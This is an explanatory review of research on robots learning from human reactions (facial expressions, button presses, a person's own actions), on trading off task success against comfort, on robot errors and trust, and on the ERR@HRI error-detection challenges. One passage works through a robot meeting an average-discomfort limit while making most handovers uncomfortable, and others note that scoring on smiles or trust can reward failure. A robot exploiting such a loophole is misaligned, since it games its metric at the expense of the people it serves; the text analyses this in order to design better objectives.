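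Afterwards, the team trained a neural network to tell from two seconds of video, centred on a key press, whether the press was positive or negative. They tested it on people it had not trained on:

| Told that faces would count | Leaderboard | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 66% |
| Yes | No | 70% |
| No | Yes | 73% |
| Yes | Yes | 78% |

Random guessing scored about 50%. People who thought their facial expressions mattered moved their mouths more, so some of the improvement probably comes from posed expressions. The leaderboard helped slightly more than the instruction did, which is more encouraging for implicit feedback because people in the leaderboard group had no reason to perform for the camera. But their expressions might have been partly about losing to someone else, so a robot that treated them as reactions to its latest move would sometimes be wrong.

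Li and colleagues then tested whether an agent could learn from the predicted judgements alone. They replayed each trainer's session rather than running a live one, and replaced every key press with the network's guess from the face. For the first three groups, the resulting agents played only slightly better than agents trained on random feedback. For the fourth, they scored around 10, compared with about 20 for agents that received the correct sign of every press. Both scores are low, since completing a level earns 100 points.

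The replay also gave the program the exact time of each key press, so it only had to work out which key the trainer had pressed. A robot that learns from faces alone would not have this information, and would first have to work out which of a person's many expressions are judgements.

The score is a questionable measure of success here. After a while, many trainers began teaching Mario to do things like pick up mushrooms, which earn no points, and the scores fell. An agent that correctly inferred what these trainers wanted would have picked up the mushrooms.

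### Which helper do you prefer?

In the Space Invaders experiment, Candon asked players afterwards which behaviour they preferred. Sixty percent preferred late help, 26% preferred early help, and the rest had no preference. Candon had not paid them according to the partner's score or asked them to teach the partner, so their answers come closer to a wish they already had, and their stated preference is the only correct answer.

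Adding facial and head movements to the questionnaire answers improved the predictions of three of the four types of model and made the fourth worse. The most informative inputs were answers to questions such as how much the player liked the partner's behaviour and how annoying it was, which come close to asking for the preference directly. Facial measurements came next. The most important included blinking in the game with late help, and raised brows, lowered lip corners and stretched lips in the game with early help. Candon did not test a model that used only faces, so the result does not show how well a robot would do without a questionnaire.

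Researchers need recordings of people's reactions, along with those people's own judgements, to estimate how likely a reaction is when someone is pleased or displeased. Candon and colleagues released two such datasets, called REACT. The first has about 864 minutes of the 72 people who played Space Invaders beside the Nao robot, with their key presses and a log of the game. The second has about 160 minutes of 40 people being photographed by a small robot called Shutter. Before each of six photographs, Shutter performed four actions, such as telling a joke, asking the person to relax or changing its pose. The participants rated how well it had done.

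Although people's faces moved slightly less as the photography sessions went on, they moved more within each series of four actions. A robot that uses fixed probabilities will misread both changes. Suppose that after an hour, people who mind the gripper frown after 25% of close handovers instead of 50%, and people who don't mind frown after 10% instead of 20%. A frown still multiplies the odds that someone minds by 2.5, but the absence of a frown is now weaker evidence that they don't. At the start it lowered the probability that someone minds from 0.50 to 0.38, but after an hour it should lower it only to 0.45. A robot that kept the old probabilities would gradually become too confident that people who didn't frown were content.

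### Learning from the person's own work

Faces are not the only evidence available while someone works with a robot. PIE, short for preference learning from implicit and explicit feedback, combines button presses with what the person does in the shared task. Candon and colleagues developed it for the pizza experiment, in which the robot passes the ingredients. The hidden reward has two parts:

R = R_goal + λ R_pref

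R_goal rewards progress towards the right pizza, and the robot knows it from the start. R_pref covers how the person likes to get there, and λ sets how much that matters. For the robot's action a_R and the person's action a_H in state s,

R_pref = w · (φ_R(s, a_R) + φ_H(s, a_H)).

Here φ_R and φ_H describe each action with eight features. Six concern the order of ingredients, such as cheese before sauce, and two concern how many containers should be on the work surface at once. The robot has to find the eight weights in w.

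The same w appears in both halves of the formula, so the robot can learn from someone else's work. If a person who could have added sauce adds cheese first, the weight for cheese before sauce probably favours that order. The robot should then pass the cheese first, even though it has never put cheese on a pizza itself.

PIE sorts the robot's actions into accepted and rejected ones, just as it does the person's. Praise accepts what the robot did and rejects the alternatives. Criticism rejects what the robot did and accepts everything else it could have done. The probability of the feedback is then

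P(feedback | w) = Σ_accepted exp(β r(a)) / Σ_all exp(β r(a)),

which is the choice model of Jeon and colleagues applied to sets of actions.

Suppose the robot can pass cheese, sauce or mushrooms. It passes the sauce, and the person presses the button for criticism. If they want cheese first, passing cheese is worth 1 and the others 0. With β = 1, the probability of this criticism is then (e + 1)/(e + 2) ≈ 0.79. If they want sauce first, it is 2/(e + 2) ≈ 0.42. Starting from equal odds, the criticism raises the probability of "cheese first" to 0.65. If the person then reaches past the sauce and adds cheese, with all three available, the probability of that action is 0.58 if they want cheese first and 0.21 if they want sauce first. This raises the probability of "cheese first" to 0.83. In this example, the person's own action is stronger evidence than the criticism because it picks out one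 option, while the criticism only excludes one.

PIE keeps several candidate weight lists and adjusts each one to maximize the probability of all the feedback so far. It multiplies the probabilities, so it assumes that each action and button press is independent evidence.

#### Simulated and real cooks

Candon and colleagues first ran 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each, under several assumptions about how rational the person was. The average straight-line distance between the estimated weights and the true ones was 0.15 with both kinds of feedback, 0.24 with the person's actions alone and 0.25 with buttons alone. The error was larger when the robot misjudged how rational the simulated person's actions were. Unlike real people, the simulated people chose their actions by the same formula that the robot used to interpret them, and pressed a button without mistakes after every robot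 action.

Twenty-one people then made three pizzas each with a real robot arm, while Shutter talked to them and sometimes reminded them to give feedback. Each person chose their preferences from a list, so the researchers knew what the robot was supposed to find. The researchers estimated each person's β from a practice pizza and ran the learning program on the recordings afterwards.

| Evidence used | Error in the weights | Actions that would go against the person's preferences |
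|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 1.01 | 47% |
| The person's actions only | 0.91 | 33% |
| Both | 0.85 | 36% |

The differences in weight error were in the expected direction but could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The last column estimates how often a robot using the learned weights would depart from the best action. Adding the buttons to the person's actions did not reduce that rate. The learning took place afterwards, so nobody experienced a robot that had adapted to them.

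PIE does not use facial expressions, so it does not test whether a frown would help once the robot can already see which ingredient someone reaches for. Adding them would require a model of how likely each expression is for a given reward, as in EMPATHIC, and a way to decide how much to trust that model. Currently, PIE's only rule for resolving conflicts between signals is to multiply their probabilities.

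Conflicts are harder to resolve when more than one person is present. Candon describes a robot that hands Alice a topping. Alice smiles, Bob presses the button for bad work, and Alice then looks sad. Her sadness may be a reaction to Bob rather than to the topping. Even if the robot inferred this, it would have two hidden reward functions to satisfy, and PIE has only one set of weights.

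## When task success and human response point different ways

The pizza robot could make progress on the pizza and respect the cook's preferences at the same time, because putting the cheese under the sauce still makes a complete pizza. A robot arm that hands out cups may have to choose between task success and a good human response. If it keeps its gripper well away from people's hands, fewer people flinch, but more fail to get hold of the cup.

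### Three ways to combine the goals

Let S(π) be the share of attempts that succeed when the robot follows policy π. Let C(π) be the average comfort of the people it serves, from 0 (as uncomfortable as the measure allows) to 1 (fully comfortable). An engineer can combine them in three ways:

- **Weighted sum:** maximise S(π) + w C(π), where w is the weight on comfort.
- **Constraint:** maximise S(π) while keeping discomfort, 1 − C(π), at or below a limit d.
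- **Strict priority:** find the policies with the highest S(π), and use C(π) only to break ties.

The storytelling Tega robot used a weighted sum that counted engagement and learning equally. *Engagement in Human-Agent Interaction* describes a Pepper robot that Gao and colleagues also trained for both goals. It taught people to solve logic puzzles, and learned to choose supportive remarks that maximised progress and engagement together. The greeter robot's rule of never coming closer than one metre works as a constraint.

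Suppose robot A delivers 95% of its cups with an average comfort of 0.4, and robot B delivers 90% with an average comfort of 0.8. In a weighted sum, A scores 0.95 + 0.4w and B scores 0.90 + 0.8w, so B wins when

0.4w > 0.05, or w > 0.125.

At a weight of 0.125, taking people from complete discomfort to complete comfort counts as much as 12.5 more deliveries in every 100. An engineer who would give up more deliveries than that for the same gain in comfort should choose B.

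With a constraint on discomfort, the choice between A and B depends on the limit. A's discomfort is 0.6 and B's is 0.2. A limit of 0.5 rules out A, so B is chosen, however many more cups A delivers. A limit of 0.7 allows both, and A is chosen because it delivers more cups.

A limit on average discomfort has a loophole, though. Suppose a single robot can behave like either A or B, and learns to respect a limit of 0.5 by adjusting the weight on comfort after each round of handovers:

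w ← max(0, w + 0.5 × (discomfort − 0.5))

The robot starts with a weight of w = 0 and behaves like A. Discomfort is 0.6, so the weight rises by 0.05 per round. After three rounds it reaches 0.15, above the 0.125 threshold, and the robot switches to behaving like B. Discomfort then drops to 0.2, the weight falls back to 0, and the robot returns to A. Average discomfort over each four-round cycle is 0.5, but three of the four handovers are the uncomfortable kind. To protect each person, an engineer has to apply the limit to each handover rather than to the average.

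Giving success strict priority favours A, and would do so even if A's comfort were 0 and B's were 1. B wins if comfort comes first, though a robot that never moves might beat both. Engineers can soften the success-first rule by treating success rates within five percentage points of each other as tied, in which case B beats A on comfort. But if we add a robot C with 85% success and a comfort of 0.9, the comparisons go in a circle, because C beats B on comfort, B beats A on comfort, and A beats C on success. Engineers can avoid this by considering only robots within five points of the highest success rate, which rules out C, and then choosing the one with the highest comfort, which is B.

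Giving human responses strict priority over task success suits commands better than it suits comfort scores. If someone raises a hand to stop a delivery robot, it should stop, even if it has almost finished the delivery.

### When the comfort reading is biased

The engineer never sees C(π) itself, only an instrument's reading of it. Since A succeeds five percentage points more often than B, the weight at which B overtakes A is 0.05 divided by the measured difference in comfort:

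| Error in the reading | A's comfort | B's comfort | B wins if w is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.125 |
| Both 0.1 too high | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.125 |
| Difference halved | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| A 0.2 too high | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| A 0.4 too high | 0.8 | 0.8 | No weight is enough |

Suppose the engineer chooses w = 0.2. B scores higher if the readings are accurate, but if the instrument reads A's comfort as 0.6, A scores higher, by 1.07 to 1.06. That could happen if A is clumsy in a way that makes people laugh and the program counts laughter as comfort.

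An error that raises both readings equally doesn't change which option has the higher weighted sum, but it can change which option is chosen under a constraint. If both readings are 0.1 too high, A's discomfort appears to be 0.5 instead of 0.6, so A just meets a limit of 0.5 and is chosen for its higher success.

### Does a good response mean the robot did well?

If people's responses reliably showed how well a robot had done its job, an engineer could drop S(π) and score the response alone. The argument for doing so needs four premises:

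1. People notice how well the robot did.
2. They respond less warmly when they notice a failure.
3. The instrument measures their response correctly.
4. Everything the robot was meant to achieve is apparent by the time they respond.

Measurement is a problem of its own, but even a perfect instrument would leave the other three premises open.

People notice obvious failures, as the hallway coffee robot's users did, but they seem to be worse at noticing when a robot smoothly carries out the wrong plan. Psychologists distinguish slips, where someone carries out the right plan badly, from mistakes, where the plan itself is wrong. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people bet on a robot's performance before and after watching a video of it. The robot's perceived reliability fell by 3.4 points after a slip, but by only 0.7 after a mistake involving a stapler.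 Fourteen of the 30 people who saw the slip gave past failure as a reason to bet against the robot, while three of the 30 who saw the stapler mistake said that failure had influenced their bet. Some of the others may not have realised that the robot had failed. The evidence that the type of failure mattered was weak overall. Still, a robot scored on people's reactions would get little warning of errors that they miss.

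### The faulty robot that people liked more

People do not always respond less warmly to a robot when they notice it fail. In *To err is robot*, Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues (2017) had a Nao robot interview 45 people and then give them tasks with LEGO bricks, in sessions of about twelve minutes. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. It made no errors with 24 of the people and eight with each of the other 21. For example, it interrupted an answer, got stuck repeating a sentence, told people to throw three blocks on the floor and failed to grasp a picture they had made.

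Participants rated the faulty robot 4.30 out of 5 for likeability and the faultless one 3.93. All 21 people who interacted with the faulty robot noticed its errors; 18 visibly reacted, and the other three mentioned them afterwards. Participants rated the two robots about equally intelligent.

The difference in liking was only just significant (p = 0.044), and Mirnig and colleagues compared two other ratings, so it could be a chance result. They had predicted it from the pratfall effect, the finding that a blunder can make an impressive person more attractive, perhaps by making them seem more human. But people rated the faulty robot as slightly, though not significantly, less humanlike than the faultless one. One participant, quoted in Inverse, thought it would be scary if everything went smoothly, because that would be too humanlike. For that person, the errors may have helped by making the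 robot seem less human.

Mirnig and colleagues describe two other experiments that also measured task performance, and in both it was worse when people's enjoyment or liking was higher. In one, Ragni and colleagues had people compete against a robot at reasoning and memory. People enjoyed the competition more when the robot made errors, but they considered the robot less competent and reliable, and task performance was worse. In the other, Salem and colleagues found that people liked a robot more when its gestures did not match its words, but did worse at the task.

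*Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018) suggests caution about such results because the errors were not critical and hardly mattered to the participants. People can easily laugh at a robot that gets stuck on the word "yellow" when nothing depends on the tower of bricks.

In most newer experiments, errors make people respond worse. *Errors and mistakes in human-robot interactions*, a 2026 editorial by Giuliani, Tian and colleagues that Mirnig co-wrote, summarises a study by Jorge and colleagues in which people worked with an automated partner on a simulated house move. When the partner failed, people trusted and liked it less, and became less reliable partners themselves.

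Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors*, compared politeness with correctness. Thirty engineering students used a robot arm that brought them coloured cubes, and another 29 used a wheeled robot that collected letters from rooms in a maze. Each student tried a polite and a strict version, with and without errors. They rated the strict robot that made no errors above the polite one that made errors.

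However, the two versions made different errors. The polite arm let people choose a colour and then brought the wrong one, whereas the strict arm chose for them and brought the cubes in an awkward order. Ignoring a direct request may be more annoying than bad planning, so the experiment could understate how much politeness helps.

### The same result, a different response

A person's response to a success or failure also depends on what came before it. Some people who returned to the coffee robot after seeing it fail were delighted when it worked. Stiber and colleagues describe one who leaned in, smiled and gave a thumbs up. Others reacted when the robot completed a step it had failed on an earlier visit, such as picking up the capsule. A robot that always picks up the capsule doesn't give people that relief, so a score based on smiles could favour one that used to fail.

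In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people assembled six puzzles with a robot arm that failed in three of them. For some people, it failed the same way each time, such as by freezing for 15 seconds with a piece in its gripper. For others, it froze once, put a piece in the wrong place once and failed to grip a piece once. Trust in the robot and its perceived intelligence fell less when the failure was always the same, perhaps because people learned what to expect. People also rated the robot higher when it acknowledged that something had gone wrong.

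The results also depend on what researchers ask people. *Sequential model based on human cognitive processing to robot acceptance* found that after a minor failure, people were more willing to interact with a robot again if it was polite or looked more appealing. Neither trait significantly affected how much they thought the robot had contributed to the goal. Asking about contribution is therefore a better way to assess performance, because willingness to interact again partly reflects the robot's politeness and appearance.

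### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) tracked several of these responses at once in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, published in *Science Robotics*. They recorded brain activity, the hormone oxytocin, self-reported trust and decisions in people talking with a Pepper robot.

In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty men each spent about two and a half hours in the laboratory. Half met an expressive Pepper robot that made eye contact, gestured and nodded, and half met one that said the same things but stayed still. A hidden operator controlled both. After some small talk, each man picked the most useful item for surviving on a desert island, and the robot argued for a different one. He also ranked five paintings, heard the robot's critique and could then change his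 ranking. The robot behaved well in the first two sessions, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices with illogical arguments.

Once the robot began making errors, the men changed their decisions to match its suggestions less than half as often. Their trust in both versions of the robot also fell. When the expressive robot made errors, the men showed more activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex that people use to reason about other minds. Oxytocin, a hormone best known for its role in bonding, rose when the robot made errors. Higher levels were associated with lower trust, most strongly among men who had met the expressive robot. Topoglu and colleagues suggest that oxytocin made the men more alert to broken social norms.

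The team's descriptions differ on how much more errors harmed the expressive robot. According to George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it*, trust in that robot fell faster and further. Drexel University reports that self-reported trust dropped sharply for both robots, but that this loss changed the men's behavior only with the expressive one. In an article for general readers, *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) write that errors damaged trust and influence either way, and that expressiveness changed how the brain responded to the errors. The well-supported finding is that errors reduced both robots' influence and the men's trust in them. The claim that expressiveness made these losses worse depends more on statistical links between brain activity, oxytocin, trust and decisions, which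 the researchers call exploratory.

The errors came in the third session, when the men may also have been tired or bored. Topoglu and colleagues checked the oxytocin pattern with the order varied and found small effects in the same direction. All the participants were men, so the hormone results may not apply to women.

We would also expect a robot's influence to fall if people respond sensibly. If a robot gives an illogical reason for taking the mirror instead of the water, its listener should ignore it. De Visser, one of the researchers, told George Mason University that trust should be calibrated rather than maximised. All three ways of combining the goals assume that a higher response score is always better, but the best level of trust depends on how reliable the robot is. An engineer who maximised trust would favour a robot that people believe even when it is wrong.

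### Engagement and learning

Errors are visible when they happen, but a child being taught by a robot may have no idea how much they will remember. The child's enthusiasm can therefore be a poor measure of whether the lesson worked.

Kennedy, Baxter and Belpaeme (2015), in *The Robot Who Tried Too Hard*, taught prime numbers to children aged seven and eight. Some had a sociable Nao robot that used their names, looked back at them and gave them extra practice on the divisions they found hard. Others had a deliberately awkward one that looked away from them and waved in the middle of a sentence. A third group heard the same lessons from a touchscreen. Before and after the lesson, the children sorted 12 numbers into prime and not prime:

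| Teacher | Children | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward robot | 11 | 6.27 | 8.45 | 2.18 |
| Sociable robot | 12 | 5.83 | 7.17 | 1.34 |
| Screen only | 11 | 5.91 | 7.36 | 1.45 |

Only the children with the awkward robot improved significantly. Children with the sociable robot looked at it more, especially during the lesson on primes, when they watched it for 27 seconds a minute, compared with 17 for the awkward robot. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that the sociable robot distracted children from the worked examples, which were on the screen. Afterwards, 64% of the children with the awkward robot described it as like a teacher, but only 17% of those with the sociable one did, although the experimenters had introduced both as teachers.

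This experiment is weak evidence that a friendlier robot teaches less well, though people often take it to show that. A significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in another do not establish a difference between the groups, and Kennedy and colleagues did not test the difference directly. Their figures imply a difference of 0.84 points, with a standard error of about 1.2, so it could easily be chance. The robots' teaching also differed. The awkward robot reminded every child of each division rule, while the sociable one did so only after a mistake and gave less than half as many reminders per child. The experiment does show that paying more attention to a robot does not necessarily lead to more learning.

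A larger experiment supports that narrower conclusion. In *The Effects of Feedback on Children's Engagement and Learning Outcomes*, de Haas, Vogt and Krahmer (2020) had 72 five-year-olds learn English animal names from a robot over three sessions. In one session the robot used feedback that student teachers had recommended, varying its praise and letting the child try again after a wrong answer. In another it used feedback they had advised against, such as a bare "Well done!", and in a third it gave none. The children tended to be more engaged when the robot used the recommended feedback, but on average they learned the same number of words in every session. The researchers measured engagement with the robot separately from engagement with the task, since a child can be fascinated by a robot and ignore the task. They also note that feedback may matter more when the material is harder.

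Children can also prefer a robot without learning more from it. *ELLA* (2026) cites a study in which children aged four to six learned about as much from a robot, an adult and a tablet over two sessions, but strongly preferred the robot. An evaluation based only on the children's responses would have ranked the robot well ahead of the other two, despite the similar learning.

Engagement and learning also often rise together. The same review cites a two-month programme in which a robot improved young children's storytelling and word recognition more than a tablet did. The storytelling Tega led to more engagement and learning than a fixed curriculum. Baxter, Ashurst and colleagues (2017) found that a robot that personalised its behaviour was better accepted in the classroom and taught children more of a new subject than one that did not.

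Kennedy's later research makes the sociable robot's result look less general. Kennedy (2017), in *The Impact of Robot Tutor Social Behaviour on Children*, found that children generally learned more when a robot used more of the gestures and glances that make a teacher seem close and attentive, but these signals also had to fit together. Engagement doesn't always predict learning, so a designer of a robot tutor still has to test what the children learned.

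### Is success alone enough?

A robot working near people should be scored on more than task success, because it can complete its task and still do it badly. Task success alone is enough for scoring a laundry robot in an empty room.

The robot arm in the handover experiment could deliver an object and still leave people less trusting or feeling less safe. Intruding on someone's personal space may not delay a robot travelling through a building, but Tabatabaei and colleagues cite research by Garcia and colleagues in which such intrusions reduced people's trust in the robot more than abrupt stops or badly taken corners did. A success score based only on arrival times would wrongly rank an abrupt stop as worse than an intrusion, because the stop delays the robot.

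A robot can also complete a task and still be unpleasant. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, students gave their highest ratings to the polite robot that made no errors, placing it above the strict robot that also made none. Correctness mattered more to their ratings than politeness did.

Robots can also exclude people. Suppose two robot arms and a person are assembling furniture, and the arms finish sooner by passing all the parts to each other. The furniture is perfect, but the person has had nothing to do, and inspecting the furniture wouldn't reveal that. Thompson and colleagues quote a study that found parallels between being excluded by robots and being excluded by people, and concluded that such experiences could affect people's emotions and behaviour.

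Adding "without startling anyone" to the definition of success would bring the human response back as a constraint, with a very low limit on how much the robot may startle people. A slight flinch would then count as a failure as bad as dropping the cup, which is rarely what anyone wants.

### Reactions, judgements and lasting benefits

So far, "human response" has covered both a flinch during a handover and a rating ten minutes later. Both differ from a lasting benefit, such as still remembering a word the next month, and a robot may do well on one of the three and badly on another.

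People's reactions to a robot can fade quickly. Giuliani and colleagues describe a study by Chang and colleagues of a wearable robot that helps people grip objects. When it made errors, people trusted it less and used more of their own strength, but their trust recovered once the robot became reliable again. A trust score taken during the errors would have been much lower than one taken afterwards. Trust can also rise while a robot's error rate stays constant, as it did over several sessions with a Nao robot in a study by Alzahrani and colleagues that Tabatabaei and colleagues cite.

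A robot that makes mistakes can sometimes help a person more than one that performs well. Tarakli, Vinanzi and colleagues (2025), in *Robots and Children that Learn Together*, had primary school children teach French words and grammar to a small humanoid robot. The robot guessed at first and learned from the child's judgement of each answer. Compared with children who practised alone on a tablet, those who taught the robot retained more, especially of the grammar, and the ones who had known least beforehand benefited most. A robot that already knew French would have answered more questions correctly but left the children with nothing to correct. The tablet group had neither a robot nor anyone to teach, so the comparison does not show how much the robot itself contributed.

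The conflict is especially sharp for a rehabilitation robot. Suppose it helps someone regain the use of an arm after a stroke, over 20 tiring and sometimes painful sessions. Each session's discomfort counts as −1, and the regained movement counts as +50 after the last session. Without discounting, the programme is worth 50 − 20 = 30. But a learning robot usually discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 per session, the discomfort totals −8.8 and the recovery is worth only 50 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 6.1, so the robot would get more reward by letting the patient rest. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discomfort totals −18.2 and the recovery is worth 40.9, so the programme is worthwhile. A robot rewarded only for the patient's expression would let them rest whatever the discount factor, because its reward would not include the recovery.

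Scoring the robot on completed exercises would not solve the problem either. Kumar and colleagues mention an experiment in which a humanoid robot made negative remarks to people while they exercised. The participants performed better but disliked the robot. Over 20 sessions, momentary dislike can matter even to an engineer who cares only about recovery, because patients can leave. If 2% of a gentle robot's remaining patients quit after each session, about 67% will complete the programme. If 5% of a harsh robot's do, only 36% will. Even if everyone who finished with the harsh robot recovered 30% better, the average benefit per starting patient would be 0.36 × 1.3 ≈ 0.47 of a normal recovery, compared with 0.67 for the gentle one.

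The robot still needs a rule for when the patient refuses to go on. If it maximizes a weighted sum of expected recovery and the patient's reactions, a large enough expected recovery outweighs any refusal. It makes more sense for the robot to always obey an instruction to stop, and otherwise to aim for the best recovery within a pain limit agreed by the patient and therapist. If the patient grimaced while the pain was below that limit, the robot would check on them and could continue if they agreed.

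## How accurately machines detect reactions

A rehabilitation robot can check on a grimacing patient only if it notices the grimace. Most tests of this ability measure only whether a program can tell from people's reactions that a robot has just made a mistake. Results range from no better than guessing to detecting every error in the test.

### The usual test

ERR@HRI is a yearly competition in which research teams build programs to detect robots' errors from recordings of people. Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025), in *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, describe the second edition, which followed a typical procedure:

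1. Researchers stage errors, or record a machine that makes its own. In this case, 42 people talked with a social robot or a voice assistant, both built on large language models, about things like planning a day trip. The machines sometimes interrupted, misunderstood or failed to answer.
2. Cameras and microphones record the people, and researchers mark when each error starts and ends.
3. Software turns the recordings into numbers. Cao and colleagues used 581 of them, covering action units, head position, tone of voice and the words spoken.
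4. A program cuts each recording into overlapping windows. These lasted three seconds, with a new one starting every half second. A window counts as an error if any part of it overlaps with one.
5. Errors are rare, so the researchers add artificial examples made by blending real ones. Otherwise the classifier may learn to ignore errors.
6. A classifier learns from some of the people. Cao and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.
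7. The researchers test the classifier on people it has never seen.

Neighbouring windows share 2.5 of their three seconds, so a random split would put nearly identical windows in the training and test data, and a classifier could score well by memorising them. Splitting the data by person prevents this and also shows whether a robot could detect reactions in people who weren't in the training data.

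A robot that stays with one person could learn how that person reacts. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) reports that the best programs trained on a single person detected errors with an average accuracy of 93.5% across 26 people. That is encouraging for household robots, although the figure means little unless we know how common the errors were. The robot would also first have to make enough mistakes in front of its owner to learn from the reactions.

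### Three years of ERR@HRI

The first competition, described in *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2024), used recordings of a robot coach leading employees through well-being exercises at their workplace over four weeks. Of the 43 employees, 23 agreed to share their data, about 700 minutes in total. The teams had to detect the robot's mistakes, moments when the user seemed awkward, and "ruptures", meaning either of the two. They could train their programs on data from 18 people, and the organisers tested the programs on data from the other five.

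The organisers also built a simple baseline program for the teams to beat. It was right 71% of the time about whether the robot was making a mistake. But mistakes took up only 17% of the test recordings, so a program that always answered "no mistake" would have been right 83% of the time. The competition therefore also used macro F1, the average of the F1 for detecting mistakes and the F1 for detecting their absence. Always answering "no mistake" scores 0 on the first and 0.90 on the second, for a macro F1 of 0.45. The baseline's macro F1 was 0.54 for mistakes, 0.57 for awkwardness and 0.42 for ruptures. Spitale and colleagues describe these scores as slightly above chance.

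A poor detector can still have a respectable macro F1. Janssens, Verhelst and De Coster (2024), who entered the competition, report in *Predicting Errors and Failures in Human-Robot Interaction from Multi-Modal Temporal Data* that one of their networks had a macro F1 of 0.55 during development but an F1 of only 0.09 for the mistakes themselves. When they changed the training to penalise missed mistakes more heavily, the F1 for mistakes rose to 0.30, but accuracy fell to 45%. A program that flagged every moment as a mistake would have scored almost as well, with an F1 of 0.28, because mistakes took up about 16% of these recordings.

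On the test recordings, their best program for detecting mistakes had higher accuracy than the baseline (80% against 71%) but a slightly lower macro F1 (0.52 against 0.54). The baseline used five video frames at a time, or a sixth of a second, although the average mistake lasted 9.5 seconds. Extending the window to as much as two seconds barely changed the scores. *A Time Series Classification Pipeline for Detecting Interaction Ruptures in HRI* describes the winning entry, which combined several MiniRocket classifiers. These run many small filters over a recording and classify it by how strongly each filter responds.

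#### 2025: conversations

In the second competition, Cao and colleagues distinguished between 414 errors in which the machine departed from its designed behaviour and 224 in which the user interrupted to correct it. The baseline had an AUC of 0.59 for departures from the design and 0.70 for user corrections. Corrections were probably easier to detect because the researchers identified them by something the user visibly or audibly did, whereas users did not react to every departure from the design.

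Cao and colleagues also simulated running the baseline during a live conversation. It detected 40% of the departures from the design, with 163 false alarms, and 29% of the user corrections, with 97 false alarms. The published scores fit 34 correct detections out of 86 departures and 9 out of 31 corrections, so about 83% and 92% of the alarms, respectively, were wrong. If the 20 test conversations were of average length, the baseline raised a false alarm about a departure roughly every 70 seconds.

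The program that looked for corrections classified 97% of windows correctly. Only about 3% of windows contained a correction, so a program that never detected one would have been about as accurate. Two teams beat the baseline on both tasks.

#### 2026: webcam video

*ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) gave teams raw webcam video instead of ready-made measurements, so that a neural network could learn cues directly from the images. Participants had recorded themselves at home, so lighting and camera angles varied. They watched videos of robots and other people as bystanders and did not use a robot themselves.

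For one track, 45 people watched 40 videos in which something went wrong and six in which nothing did. The program had to tell from a viewer's face which type of video was playing. The test set had 326 recordings from nine people, and 87% of them showed someone watching a failure. The baseline's macro F1 was 0.502, which is almost exactly what random guessing would give:

| Program | F1 for failures | F1 for no failure | Macro F1 |
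|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "failure" | 0.93 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Answers "failure" at random 87% of the time | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Baseline | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

A program can get an F1 like the baseline's 0.89 for failures by predicting "failure" most of the time. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures and the share of non-failures that a program gets right, avoids this problem because any program that ignores the video scores 0.5 on average. The baseline scored 0.504. Its first correct prediction came on average 9% of the way into a failure recording, but this isn't good evidence of speed because a program that always predicted "failure" would be right from the start.

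*The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset* (2023), which introduced these recordings, reported high performance for a network from the same family. The 2026 result suggests that this performance may not hold, at least for new people.

The other track tested anticipation. Parreira, Gowdru Lingaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Idea, Right?*, had shown people videos that stopped before the outcome, such as a robot about to do something that might go badly. For the competition, programs had to tell from about two seconds of video of a viewer's face whether the viewer expected a good or bad outcome. The two answers were about equally common in this track. The baseline had an AUC of 0.564. The test used 180 recordings, which would give a standard error of about 0.04 if they were all independent. They came from only six people, so the true uncertainty is larger and the result could be chance.

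Nine teams signed up and three submitted valid models. Parreira and colleagues report that all three beat the baseline in at least one track, but don't give the models' scores. One baseline was at chance and the other was close to it, so a model could beat them and still be too weak to use.

The three competitions do not show whether the field is improving, because the people, tasks and measures changed each time. Other benchmarks do not show this either. HRIBench, which Parreira and colleagues mention, tests how well vision–language models perceive people in real time, but it does not specifically test error detection.

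### Better results with physical robots

Programs have done better when the robot's errors were physical and abrupt. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2022), 23 people believed they were programming a robot arm to unpack boxes of pasta, but the researchers had planned its movements in advance, including dropping the second box.

Every third of a second, the detector used a small neural network to classify the face as reacting to an error or not, based on the intensity of 17 facial action units. Each "error" classification scored up to 1, depending on the network's confidence, and each "no error" classification scored 0. The detector raised an alarm when the scores from the last 3.67 seconds added up to at least 6. A twitch lasting only one or two classifications could not trigger an alarm, but even a very clear reaction took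 at least six classifications, or two seconds, to detect.

Stiber and colleagues tested the detector on each person after training it on the others. It caught every error, on average about three seconds after the error began, and raised 0.61 false alarms per person. These figures cover only 19 of the 23 participants, because the researchers set aside two who showed no visible reaction to the dropped box and two who reacted strongly to almost everything the arm did. Among those four, the detector missed the error for both people who had not reacted and raised two false alarms for each of the others.

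Five new people then watched the arm sort pipes and make different errors, such as putting a pipe in the wrong bin. The detector, trained only on reactions to the dropped box, missed about a quarter of these errors and took about six seconds to detect the others. It detected physical errors, such as hitting a bin, in 2.2 seconds, but took 8.5 seconds to detect failures to pick up an object, perhaps because it was less obvious when they had begun. Training the detector on one of a person's three trials made it about 0.7 seconds faster on the other two.

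Every false alarm came from a reaction to something else the robot did, such as placing an object correctly. People also looked relieved when the arm succeeded after an earlier error. Batra and colleagues similarly found that people often reported surprise and relief after the hospital trolley worked properly. A detector that relies only on changes in someone's face will therefore sometimes flag a success as an error.

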